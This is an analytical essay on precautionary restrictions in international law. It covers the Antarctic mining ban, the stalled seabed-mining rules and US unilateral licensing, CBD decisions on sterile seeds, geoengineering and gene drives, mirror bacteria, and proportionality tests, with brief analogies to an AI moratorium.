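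Antarctica is therefore weak evidence that states regard precaution as law. Counting the mining ban as a precedent for Principle 15 would be the mistake Pedersen calls "precaution spotting".

### Licence or flat prohibition

CRAMRA was more precautionary than the Madrid Protocol in the textbook sense. Uncertainty counted against the miner, because no activity could begin until the responsible bodies had judged it acceptable, and significant harm was enough to stop it. This is close to a workable version of a reversed burden of proof. A particular mine could have been allowed if enough evidence showed it was safe, whereas the Madrid Protocol bans a mine even if the company proves it harmless.

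CRAMRA might have kept miners out just as well, at least for a while. The Office of Technology Assessment expected CRAMRA's key decisions to require consensus, so Australia could probably have joined and then blocked mines one at a time. Supporters could add that CRAMRA would have set rules before anyone found a rich deposit. The Office feared that, without any agreement, an unregulated "gold rush" could wreck the Antarctic Treaty.

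Opponents thought that the licensing system would attract miners. Companies avoid investing where their rights are unclear, so even strict rules would reduce their risk by establishing a way to get permission. Once firms had spent money on surveys and governments had staffed the committees, each refusal would have become harder to defend. This argument is speculative, but a flat ban has a practical advantage because officials do not have to weigh each application.

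Hawke's main objection was more basic. He told a German television interviewer that it made no sense to protect the last pristine wilderness with a minerals convention (Hawke, 1989, *Transcript of Unedited Interview with Susanna Biedenkopf, ZDF German TV*). An evidence threshold cannot answer this objection, because even a mine that never leaked would put roads, a port and an airstrip in a place he wanted left alone. Article 3 of the protocol reflects the same view by protecting Antarctica's "wilderness and aesthetic values" as well as its wildlife.

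The prohibition was also easier to agree on than CRAMRA, which took six years because it needed a commission, regulatory committees and rules on liability. The parties wrote the Madrid Protocol in about a year, drawing largely on recommendations they had already adopted. *New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1992), a law journal article, calls it ironic that a treaty banning mining grew out of one that permitted it.

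The Madrid Protocol still requires a licensing system before states can lift the mining ban. But no government has a duty to negotiate one, and lifting the ban depends on political agreement rather than proof that mining is safe.

### Pressure on the ban

The 2016 meeting of the treaty parties reaffirmed the ban in a resolution and noted the widespread mistake about 2048, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). The Strategist warned that year that Russia, China and Belarus had publicly mentioned a "future" interest in Antarctic resources. These remarks did not break the protocol, and none of the three governments objected to the resolution, which the parties adopted by consensus.

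In 2026 the commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine protected area, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). The commission also works by consensus, so a few members can block new protection. Consensus protects the mining ban, because a few states can stop anyone from lifting it.

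The treaty meetings have become slightly more open. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the parties published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in Hiroshima less than a month after it ended, following a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. If a government begins to question the ban in those meetings, outsiders should find out sooner.

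## Why has deep-seabed mining been delayed but not banned?

No company has begun commercial mining of the deep seabed, and none ever mined Antarctica. Governments banned Antarctic mining in 1991, but they have never banned seabed mining, because the treaty that governs the international seabed sets up a system for licensing it. States that oppose seabed mining have to work within an institution whose job includes licensing it. So far they have succeeded mostly through delay, since the institution's members have not finished the regulations that companies need. The United States, which never joined the treaty, may soon license mining outside that system.

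### The 1969 resolution

Companies are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, dark lumps the size of potatoes that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The crew of the British survey ship *Challenger* found the first ones in 1873. The largest known field lies in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

By the 1960s some firms thought mining the nodules might be profitable. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as a common heritage that no state could own and all would benefit from. Poorer countries feared that firms from rich ones would take the best sites before states agreed on rules. In December 1969 the General Assembly therefore declared, in resolution 2574 D, that states and persons were "bound to refrain" from exploiting these resources until an international regime existed.

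This was a moratorium in the strict sense, with a stated condition for ending it. The condition concerned ownership and sharing, so resolving every scientific doubt about the seabed's ecology would not have ended the moratorium. The resolution passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other countries with any prospect of mining the seabed voted against it. The US State Department treated it as a recommendation that American companies were free to disregard.

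A year later the Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. Industrial states could accept this principle because the declaration left out the earlier call to refrain from exploiting the seabed.

### An authority that has to license mining

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the principle into law in 1982. Part XI bars states from claiming any piece of the international seabed, which the treaty calls the Area, and requires them to share the economic benefits of mining it. The United States refused to sign, chiefly because of Part XI. In 1994 other governments adopted an agreement that met many of the rich countries' objections, and most of those countries then joined. The US Senate has never approved the treaty.

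The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, runs the system for its 172 members, including the European Union. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), all members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policies. A Council of 36 members supervises mining and negotiates the rules, and a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts reviews applications. The Authority has regulations for exploration but has not finished those for commercial mining, which would complete what its members call the Mining Code.

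The voting rules explain much of the delay. The Council can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, so a few objecting members can hold them up. Stopping an individual mine is much harder. If the Commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's groups, such as the big investors in seabed mining. In Antarctica, by contrast, a single claimant government could block the minerals convention.

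### Nauru's two-year deadline

The negotiators of the 1994 agreement foresaw that opponents might stall, so they let any member whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the Convention and whatever rules it has.

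Nauru used this provision in mid-2021. It sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI had held an exploration contract since July 2011, a few months after the seabed opinion that Nauru had asked for. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. The Council then set a new target of 2025 and missed that too.

Members disagree about what the missed deadline means. On a strict reading, the clause obliges the Council to approve any application that meets the Convention's terms. Opponents of mining argue that the word "consider" allows the Council to refuse, since considering an application would otherwise be pointless. In 2023 the Council said that nobody should mine commercially without regulations, but it did not say what it would do if a company applied anyway. It has not had to decide, because NORI never applied.

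No new target date has replaced 2025, and Nauru, whose delegates now use the name Naoero, complained in July 2026 that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". That month IISD found progress on test mining, preventing monopolies and deciding who really controls a mining company, but environmental thresholds and profit-sharing were still unsettled.

### The case for a pause

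In August 2024, 32 states wanted a moratorium or "precautionary pause", according to IPS's *Pivotal Shift at Seabed Authority* (2024). By the end of July 2026, IISD counted 46, after Malawi, Madagascar, Romania, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined. The terms overlap, and most of these governments want no commercial mining until scientists know more, but France has called for a ban.

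Their legal argument starts from Article 145 of the Convention, which requires the Authority to ensure effective protection of the marine environment from the harmful effects of mining. They argue that the Authority cannot ensure protection from effects it cannot yet identify. In allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025), Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, says that drafting regulations amid so much uncertainty directly contradicts this duty. Supporters can add that the 2011 opinion made precaution part of a sponsoring state's due diligence, and that plausible indications of risk from seabed mining are easy to find.

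Some go further and reverse the burden of proof. The Republic of the Congo objected in 2026 that nobody had shown that mining was compatible with effective protection of the marine environment, which is a reason to refuse every application until somebody does.

Supporters of a pause can also answer the complaint that the Convention contains no procedure for one. The Assembly may set general policies, which the Council must follow, and a pause could be such a policy. But the Assembly has not even agreed on a general policy for protecting the marine environment, which some members have sought since 2023.

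### The case that the treaty presupposes mining

Nauru replied in July 2026 that a moratorium or pause has no basis in the Convention or the 1994 agreement, and that the precautionary approach does not justify an indefinite prohibition. Japan said the Convention clearly requires the regulations to be completed. Uganda said the rules were meant to enable mining, not to delay it forever.

The text gives them a good deal of support. Part XI contains rules on contracts, on sharing revenue and on the Authority's own mining body, the Enterprise, and hardly any of this makes sense if nobody mines. The Convention also requires the Council to close a site where "substantial evidence" indicates a risk of serious harm to the environment, which seems to mean that the evidence must come before the closure. On this view, precaution belongs in the conditions of a contract, such as baseline surveys, limits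 on sediment and a duty to stop if the damage exceeds what the miner predicted. The judges also used precaution this way in 2011, when they told sponsors what care to take and did not suggest that sponsors should refuse to take part.

The case against an open-ended ban is therefore strong, but the case against a conditional pause is weaker. An exploration contract gives a company priority over rivals if it applies to mine the same site, but no right to a mining contract. The Convention's closure rule sets out when the Council must refuse a site, which leaves room for refusing one on less evidence under Article 145. The two-year clause is the best textual argument that members may not simply wait, but it depends on somebody applying. The Convention probably permits a temporary pause, then, though it is hard to find words in it that require one.

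Supporters of a pause have not agreed on when it would end. In July 2026 Vanuatu asked the Assembly to identify the most important gaps in knowledge and a way to judge when the evidence is adequate. Delegates distinguished "best available science", which exists however little anyone knows, from "sufficient scientific evidence", which may not exist yet. They reached no consensus and will return to the question in 2027. Opus Oceani, an observer organisation, objected that science never offers certainty, which is true, but Vanuatu was asking for a lower standard. Until members define that standard, Nauru can fairly say that the pause has no clear end.

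Delay also slows the research that could end it. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission, Sissel Eriksen, reported in 2026 that many companies were spending much less on exploration than they had projected, and that they blamed the lack of mining regulations. Companies with exploration contracts collect much of the data on life in the nodule fields. During a pause, that work would need another source of money, and no member has offered enough.

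### What tests have shown about the harm

A nodule collector drives along the seabed, sucking up nodules together with the top few centimetres of mud. It destroys most of what lives in its path and throws up a cloud of sediment. The ship above releases a second cloud when it pumps the water that came up with the nodules back into the sea. Nodules grow by only millimetres in a million years, so animals that live attached to them lose that habitat permanently.

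The best measurements of mining's effects on seabed life come from a 2022 test in NORI's contract area, in which The Metals Company collected more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart et al., 2025), a study funded by the company, compared small animals in the mud, mostly worms, crustaceans and molluscs, two years before the test and two months after it. Inside the machine's tracks, the number of animals fell by 37 per cent and the number of species by 32 per cent. Where only the sediment cloud had settled, the study found no fall in the number of animals, but the balance between species had changed.

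Older tests give some idea of how the seabed recovers. In *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied a strip of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone that a prototype machine had mined in 1979. After 44 years the tracks were still visible and many groups of animals remained scarce, but some had begun to return, and the sediment cloud had left little lasting trace. In the Peru Basin, scientists dragged a plough across the seabed in 1989. Vonnahme and colleagues (2020) found that after 26 years, microbes in the disturbed mud were up to four times less active, and estimated that the microbes would need more than 50 years to recover.

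Some of the harm is therefore no longer uncertain. Mining a nodule field will kill much of the life in the tracks, and parts of it will not come back within a human lifetime. A rule against that damage would rest on prevention rather than precaution. Miners accept that the damage will occur, but argue that the affected area is small compared with the ocean floor and that mines on land cause more damage.

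Precaution matters for the effects of mining outside the tracks and at full scale. Commercial plans are to collect more than a million tonnes of nodules a year, hundreds of times what the 2022 test collected. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists, told the Assembly in July 2026 that researchers still do not know how far the effects would spread, how the effects of several mines would add up, how ecosystems would recover or how well many of the proposed safeguards would work. Biologists have not described around nine in ten of the species they believe live in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and they cannot say whether a mine would wipe out a species without knowing where else it lives.

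The risk also depends on the deposit. The conservation union IUCN reports that 62 per cent of the mollusc species that live only around undersea hot springs are threatened with extinction because of the potential effects of mining. The case for leaving hot springs alone is therefore much stronger than the case for closing every nodule field, but a single pause for the whole Area would treat both the same.

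### The American route

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under US law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to speed up seabed mining in and beyond American waters. They were to use the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 for the international seabed, a law Congress passed while the Convention was still being negotiated. The subsidiary applied within days.

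The US government's legal argument has changed little since the 1960s. Its delegates told the Assembly in July 2026 that Part XI is a contract among the states that joined it, and that the older customary freedom of the high seas still entitles everyone else to mine. They added that long delays and broad moratoriums carry their own risks, because they would leave other countries in control of the supply of critical minerals. France, Switzerland and many others replied that only the Authority may license mining in the Area. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned in 2025 that unilateral mining would violate international law.

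The application directly threatens the Authority. According to Antsygina's legal commentary *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, the areas the American subsidiary wants to mine substantially overlap those that NORI and its sister company Tonga Offshore Mining hold under contracts with the Authority. Applications under the US law also cover about 80,000 square kilometres the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise, which is supposed to give developing countries a share in the business.

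In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any companies were breaking their contracts. Two companies under scrutiny, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, sued the Authority at the Seabed Disputes Chamber in June 2026, in the Chamber's first contested cases. They complained that nobody had told them what they had supposedly done wrong and asked the judges to suspend the inquiry.

In its orders of 18 July 2026, the Chamber unanimously declined to suspend the inquiry. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges in NORI's case told the Authority to follow due process and give the company enough information to answer the questions meaningfully, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The orders are provisional and procedural. The judges did not rule on whether a company may hold a contract from the Authority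 while its sister company seeks the same nodules through Washington. Judge Kittichaisaree indicated that the Chamber could take this up when it hears the full case.

Two days after the orders, the Council considered extending NORI's contract. Greenpeace wanted members to use the decision to respond to unilateral mining. Several European states insisted that an extension would not prejudge the inquiry, and the Council then granted NORI five more years. Tonga Offshore Mining's contract expires on 11 January 2027. The Authority has so far penalized neither company.

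Members also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on the American route. Carvalho's draft questions were whether the rule against appropriating the Area has become customary law, which would bind the United States, and what members must do to avoid recognising minerals taken in breach of that rule. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle. Most others thought the questions needed work, and the Assembly postponed the matter until 2027.

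The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the subsidiary's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 because the agency had not published the studies behind its decision. The company expects a ruling on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

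The auction of 19 November 2026 differed because it covered seabed off American Samoa that the United States controls. The Authority has no jurisdiction there, so a pause adopted by its members would not apply. A startup called Wetstone U.S. Ventures won both 20-year leases at the minimum bid of $3 million each, according to Wieffering (2026), in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, gives the area as 31.5 million acres, so the company paid about 19 cents an acre. Nobody bid against it. Wetstone may now survey the seabed and has the exclusive right to mine there if it passes further environmental reviews.

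Three lawsuits seek to stop the leases. Three days before the auction, a court found that the National Marine Fisheries Service broke the Endangered Species Act with a "cramped, expedited, informal" review of the danger to protected species. Wieffering reported on the day of the sale that no company had yet started commercial deep-seabed mining.

### What one outsider does to a pause

A pause among the Authority's members would not bind the United States, and companies from countries that observed the pause could still use the American route. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, needed only to set up another subsidiary in the United States to do this, and it kept its contracts with the Authority.

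The United States would still have environmental duties. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law requires it to prevent pollution, use due diligence and assess environmental impact, even though Part XI does not bind it. He also points out that the London Convention on dumping, to which the United States belongs, leaves out discharges from seabed mining because its drafters assumed that a seabed regime would deal with them. His argument about custom fits the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, which bases precaution on a duty that every state owes. But a government can meet such duties by studying the risk and attaching conditions to the licence, so they would not oblige the United States to observe a pause.

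An outsider also changes the argument inside the Authority. Members who want to mine can say that waiting lets the Americans take the nodules, and that a finished code is the best defence. Opponents answer that rules written in a hurry would allow the same damage and make it look more legitimate. The opponents have not lost ground so far, since their numbers kept growing after the executive order. But a pause is easiest to defend when everyone waits, and each year of American preparation makes it harder to accept for other states that want to mine. An AI moratorium that left out a country with leading laboratories would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because seabed mining has not yet made anyone a profit.

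The members have some power over an American mine, because it would need ships, lenders, refineries and customers, and many of these are in their countries. Buyers might also doubt that the seller owned the metal. In July the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, urged governments to stop their citizens and companies from taking part in unilateral mining without first waiting for an advisory opinion. Allseas, the contractor that supplied the ship and the collector for the 2022 test, has its headquarters in Switzerland, which at the same meeting reaffirmed its support for a moratorium or pause.

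## Have states restricted technologies that did not yet work?

Companies already had machines that could collect nodules or pour iron into the sea when governments restricted those activities. Biotechnology and climate engineering offer closer parallels to an AI capability that nobody has built. Three of these parallels come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every state except the United States has joined. Its members usually meet every two years to adopt decisions, which are soft law. The fourth, the mirror-image bacterium, does not exist, and so far only scientists and expert committees have called for restraint.

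| Technology | How far it had got | Feared harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seeds (2000) | Patented but not on sale | Farmers could not save seed | Members recommended withholding approval |
| Climate geoengineering (2010) | Mostly models and small trials | Disrupted rainfall, damaged ecosystems | Members invited states to prevent it, except for small-scale research |
| Gene drives (2018) | Worked in caged insects | Lasting changes to wild species | Members set conditions for release |
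| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Nobody could make one | Infections and ecological damage without natural checks | Scientists warned against making them |

### Sterile seeds

Many farmers keep part of their harvest to sow the next year. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company patented a way to engineer plants whose seeds would not germinate, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every season. Critics called it "terminator technology". The journal report *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000) records that many people thought it and related techniques would harm food security in the developing world.

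In May 2000, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field tests of seeds made with genetic use restriction technologies until scientific data could justify them. In their decision, V/5, they cited the precautionary approach and "the current absence of reliable data". They also recommended that sales wait for assessments of the seeds' ecological, social and economic effects, and for proof of the conditions under which people could use the seeds safely and beneficially. The Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* reproduces the decision.

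This recommendation is stricter than Principle 15. The members treated the lack of data as reason enough to withhold approval, without asserting a threat of serious damage. They also reversed the burden of proof and asked for evidence of benefit as well as safety. But the recommendation was not binding, and it did not restrict laboratory or greenhouse work. The members also invited further study of possible advantages, such as stopping engineered genes from spreading to wild plants.

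Campaigners were divided about the result. ETC Group (2000) complained that a minority of northern delegates had ignored most of the world's nations and left each government to decide whether to impose a complete moratorium. GRAIN's *Sprouting up* called the wording relatively strong. The members upheld the recommendation in 2006, although industry representatives argued during the talks on extending it that they needed the technology, according to World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity*. By then Brazil had turned the recommendation into a statutory ban.

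No company has ever sold sterile seeds. But Monsanto, the largest firm involved, had already promised in October 1999 not to commercialise them, after protests and seven months before the decision. The decision may have mattered more later, since industry argued for the technology in 2006, probably because some still wanted to keep the option open. Even so, seed companies had other ways to stop farmers from saving seed, including patents, contracts and hybrid varieties that do not breed true.

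### Climate geoengineering

Climate geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal for reflecting sunlight is for aircraft to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, which would cool the planet much as a large volcanic eruption does. Spraying might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer. It might also have to go on for centuries, and if it stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump, an effect called termination shock. Some people also fear that even the prospect of spraying would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

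In October 2010, the members of the Biodiversity Convention addressed climate-related geoengineering in decision X/33. The relevant paragraph, quoted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and its risks have been properly considered. The request applies in the absence of effective global controls and cites the precautionary approach. It allows small-scale research in a controlled setting if scientists need specific data and have assessed the impact first.

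The verb "ensure" is strong, but the paragraph is on a list of guidance that the members merely "invite" governments to consider according to their national circumstances. The threshold "may affect biodiversity", however, is easy to meet. Germany's environment agency calls the decision a moratorium but notes that the smallest experiments generally fall outside it (Umweltbundesamt, 2019).

Two years later the members noted that no geoengineering method yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that there was no agreement on which institution should control it. One of the conditions for lifting the restriction therefore depended on a body that no government had proposed to create. In 2024 the members urged each other to ensure that the restriction was implemented, according to the ETC Group (2024), which campaigned for this.

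Governments have agreed on even less about sunlight reflection at the UN Environment Assembly. A Swiss proposal for an assessment of geoengineering failed in 2019. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination* (Sulyok, 2025) recounts that Switzerland proposed further work on research into sunlight reflection in February 2024, but withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. African governments refused to treat the technique as a possible answer to climate change, and they worried more about the status a study would give the idea than about its findings. The Assembly therefore produced neither a research programme nor a ban.

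That December the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment. The EU, the United States and China were all funding research, though none openly supported deployment.

### Gene drives

A normal gene has an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. Biologists can engineer a gene drive, a stretch of DNA that nearly all the offspring inherit, so that it spreads through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that spread malaria, but a drive released in one country could also spread to others and might be impossible to recall. By 2018 gene drives had worked in caged mosquitoes, but nobody had released one into the wild.

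In November 2018, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to apply a precautionary approach to engineered gene drives because of "current uncertainties". Their decision 14/19, *Synthetic biology*, also called on governments to "only consider" releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even experimentally, when a scientifically sound risk assessment had been done for each case and measures were in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities also had to be sought.

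Some negotiators called the decision a moratorium, according to Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction*, but it reads more like a list of licensing conditions. A government can go ahead with a release without waiting for any international body if it assesses it, manages the risks and consults the people affected. Campaigners had wanted a moratorium but still welcomed the decision, Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported. One reason may be that the members also set up an expert group to write guidance on risk assessment. The ETC Group (2018) expected that work to take years and to slow releases in the meantime.

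Since then the campaign for a moratorium has lost ground. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*, the World Conservation Congress rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy that observers saw as favouring case-by-case decisions. When the treaty's scientific advisers met in Nairobi in mid-2026, they could not agree on how to refer to precaution. Their draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), has the whole paragraph on precaution in brackets, with "reminds" and "urges" as alternative verbs. Another bracketed passage would have set up a new expert group, with alternative wording that the group was unnecessary.

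Target Malaria, which develops gene-drive mosquitoes, stresses in its account of the Nairobi talks, *CBD SBSTTA-28*, that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), writing in *CBD* for a network critical of the technology, wrote that the talks on assessing new applications had only "inched forward". The full conference in Yerevan that October adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. Its closing announcement, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions no moratorium.

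### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke little immune response. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

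Properties that are useful in a drug would be alarming in something that can reproduce. A mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Natural predators might not be able to digest it, and existing antibiotics might not kill it. In December 2024 a group of scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned of unprecedented risks. Most experts think such a bacterium is one to three decades away, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

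A 2025 conference on biotechnology at Asilomar in California produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would pose no severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to create something that does not yet exist. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, whose independent experts advise the UN's culture and science agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. This recommendation is the nearest thing to a UN body's call for a moratorium, but it does not bind any government.

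Governments have done little about mirror organisms. Britain's research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* asks forecasters whether bodies such as the G7, the G20 or the Biological Weapons Convention review conference will take up the issue. The draft that went to Yerevan did not mention mirror organisms.

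A government that wanted to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria would have to decide which steps towards them to ban. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and mirror genomes or a full set of mirror proteins could be key steps. A ban on only the finished organism might come too late, but a ban on every mirror molecule would block useful drugs. Researchers can learn something about the danger without creating the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules.

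### Does the duty of prevention reach an imagined technology?

None of these texts is a treaty, so anyone seeking a binding limit has to look to customary law. Sulyok, a law professor at Durham, sets out three readings of the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders as it applies to sunlight reflection, which she describes as existing only in the shared imagination of experts and politicians.

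On the strictest reading, the duty would bar states from deploying a technology, and perhaps from developing it, as long as nobody could rule out harm to other countries with certainty. She cites the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and ozone-depleting substances as evidence that international law sometimes forbids whole technologies. The comparison is limited because those technologies already existed, and states banned them by negotiating treaties rather than by reading a ban into the general duty.

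The middle reading allows the technology if states observe safeguards. In 2021 the International Law Commission, a UN expert body that helps develop international law, adopted guidelines that call for prudence, caution, openness and an environmental impact assessment when modifying the atmosphere on a large scale. Sulyok objects that this approach assumes someone could reflect sunlight without harming other countries, which some projections contradict. She also thinks words like "prudence" are too vague to offer much protection.

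Under the weakest reading of the law, a state could go ahead if it assessed the impact, tried to limit the damage and dealt with harm as it arose. Sulyok rejects this reading because it would leave almost nothing of a duty to *prevent*. She cites the International Court of Justice's judgment on the Bosnian genocide, in which the court held that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something it actively took part in.

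She concludes that there are strong arguments for treating deployment as unlawful even without a treaty. States also could not easily escape the duty by agreeing among themselves, because a treaty cannot oblige states outside it to tolerate damage they never accepted. But she acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the duty where no harm had occurred.

Two months after her article appeared, the International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion. The court said that the duty applies even where no harm has yet been caused, which counts against the weakest reading. But it also treated the duty as one of due diligence, which does not require a state to guarantee that no harm will occur, and this counts against the strictest reading. The middle reading therefore fits the opinion best. Even under that reading, a state that planned to spray the stratosphere for decades, knowing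 that this might change other countries' rainfall, would find it very hard to show that it had taken enough care.

The duty applies much less to development. A researcher who runs a climate model or tests a nozzle in a hangar creates no significant risk abroad, whatever others might later do with the results. In 2012, the biodiversity treaty's members likewise noted that precaution and customary law "may be relevant" to geoengineering but would form "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

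Mirror bacteria are different because making one could be the dangerous act. If a single escape might be irreversible, a government that let a laboratory build one would be putting neighbouring countries at risk from the first successful experiment. The duty of prevention could then apply to research, though the government could argue that secure containment was enough. One of the main disputes over capability prohibitions is whether building an AI system is more like testing a nozzle or making a mirror cell.

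### Did the restrictions stop anything?

None of the three biodiversity decisions was binding. Binding law still partly covers gene drives, because the Cartagena Protocol applies to modified organisms. It generally requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's agreement before the first shipment for release. This protects a country that imports the organisms, but does much less for a neighbouring country they spread into.

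The decisions also did not restrict most research. The sterile-seed decision held back field tests until there were data to justify them, the geoengineering decision allowed small controlled studies, and the gene-drive decision attached conditions to experimental releases. Only the appeals on mirror bacteria aim to stop scientists from making the organisms at all, and no government has turned those appeals into a rule.

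It is hard to find anything the decisions prevented. Two outdoor projects on sunlight reflection were cancelled, but Sulyok attributes the end of the British one, SPICE, to a conflict of interest and the end of Harvard University's to disagreement over how to govern the research. The absence of agreed international rules may have made the Harvard dispute harder to settle. The decisions also did not stop an American startup, Make Sunsets, from releasing balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022. Mexico's government, rather than the treaty's members together, responded by announcing a ban.

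Gene-drive developers kept working after 2018. *Malaria control* (2026), an explainer on the news site SciDev.Net, described gene-drive research that November as "nearing Africa". Individual governments again had more power than the treaty's members collectively. In 2025 Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria to stop its work there, although the genetically modified mosquitoes the project had released did not carry a gene drive.

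The clearest case of someone giving up a technology was a scientist's own decision, with no state involved. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. She abandoned the project after discussing the dangers with colleagues, and co-wrote the 2024 warning.

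## How far may precautionary measures go?

When a precautionary measure interferes with someone's rights, such as those of a foreign exporter or a company whose product already has a licence, courts ask what evidence the government had and whether a milder measure would have worked.

### A right to act and a narrower duty

Trouwborst thinks that precaution is now part of customary international law, and that state practice supports both a right and a duty to take it. In *Third Leg of the Tripod* he argues that a state may act when there are reasonable grounds for concern about significant harm to the environment, but must act only when the feared harm is serious or irreversible. If a new pesticide seems to be reducing the number of beetles on several heaths, and they would recover within a few years, a government may restrict it but does not have to. If the pesticide seems to be killing the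 last population of a beetle species, the government must act.

Trouwborst argues that the right to take precautionary measures matters when rules conflict, even though states were always free to restrict activities at home. A state that wants to keep dangerous cargoes out of waters where foreign ships have a right to sail, for instance, can invoke it against their claim. The right's weight in such conflicts is doubtful, since the Kishenganga arbitrators refused in 2013 to let precaution override India's treaty right to divert a river.

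Neither the right nor the duty to take precautionary measures applies to a merely theoretical possibility, but Trouwborst does not require scientific data. He imagines a river where dead fish float up days after a new factory starts discharging waste. Nobody has studied what the waste does to fish, and experts need weeks to find out. He thinks the authorities may suspend the factory's operations at once, because the timing alone gives them good grounds for concern.

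A state's precautionary measures must be effective, meaning likely to prevent the harm, and proportionate to the harm's combined gravity and likelihood. Trouwborst gives the example of an asteroid striking the Earth, a catastrophe with a tiny probability. He considers the two costly studies of the danger that the US Congress authorised in 1990 a proportionate response. He thinks a total ban is clearly justified where the harm is probable, very serious and irreversible. But his scale of proportionality has no numbers, so two governments could place the same risk at different points on it and both claim to be following the rule.

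He also finds that custom does not automatically reverse the burden of proof. But states often exercise their right to take precautions by forbidding an activity until its proponents show that it is relatively harmless. A moratorium can therefore be lawful even though the precautionary approach does not require one.

### The European Union's tests

In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission turned these general ideas into working criteria. The communication separates the decision whether to act from the choice of measure. Whether to act is a political question about how much risk a society accepts, and a government may decide to do nothing. If it acts, its measure has to meet the same standards as any other risk management measure.

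For the Commission, proportionality means reaching the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk. Officials should consider milder options, such as exposure limits or advice to vulnerable people. Non-discrimination means not treating a product more harshly because it comes from abroad. Consistency means that a measure against a poorly understood product should resemble those already in force for comparable products that scientists understand well.

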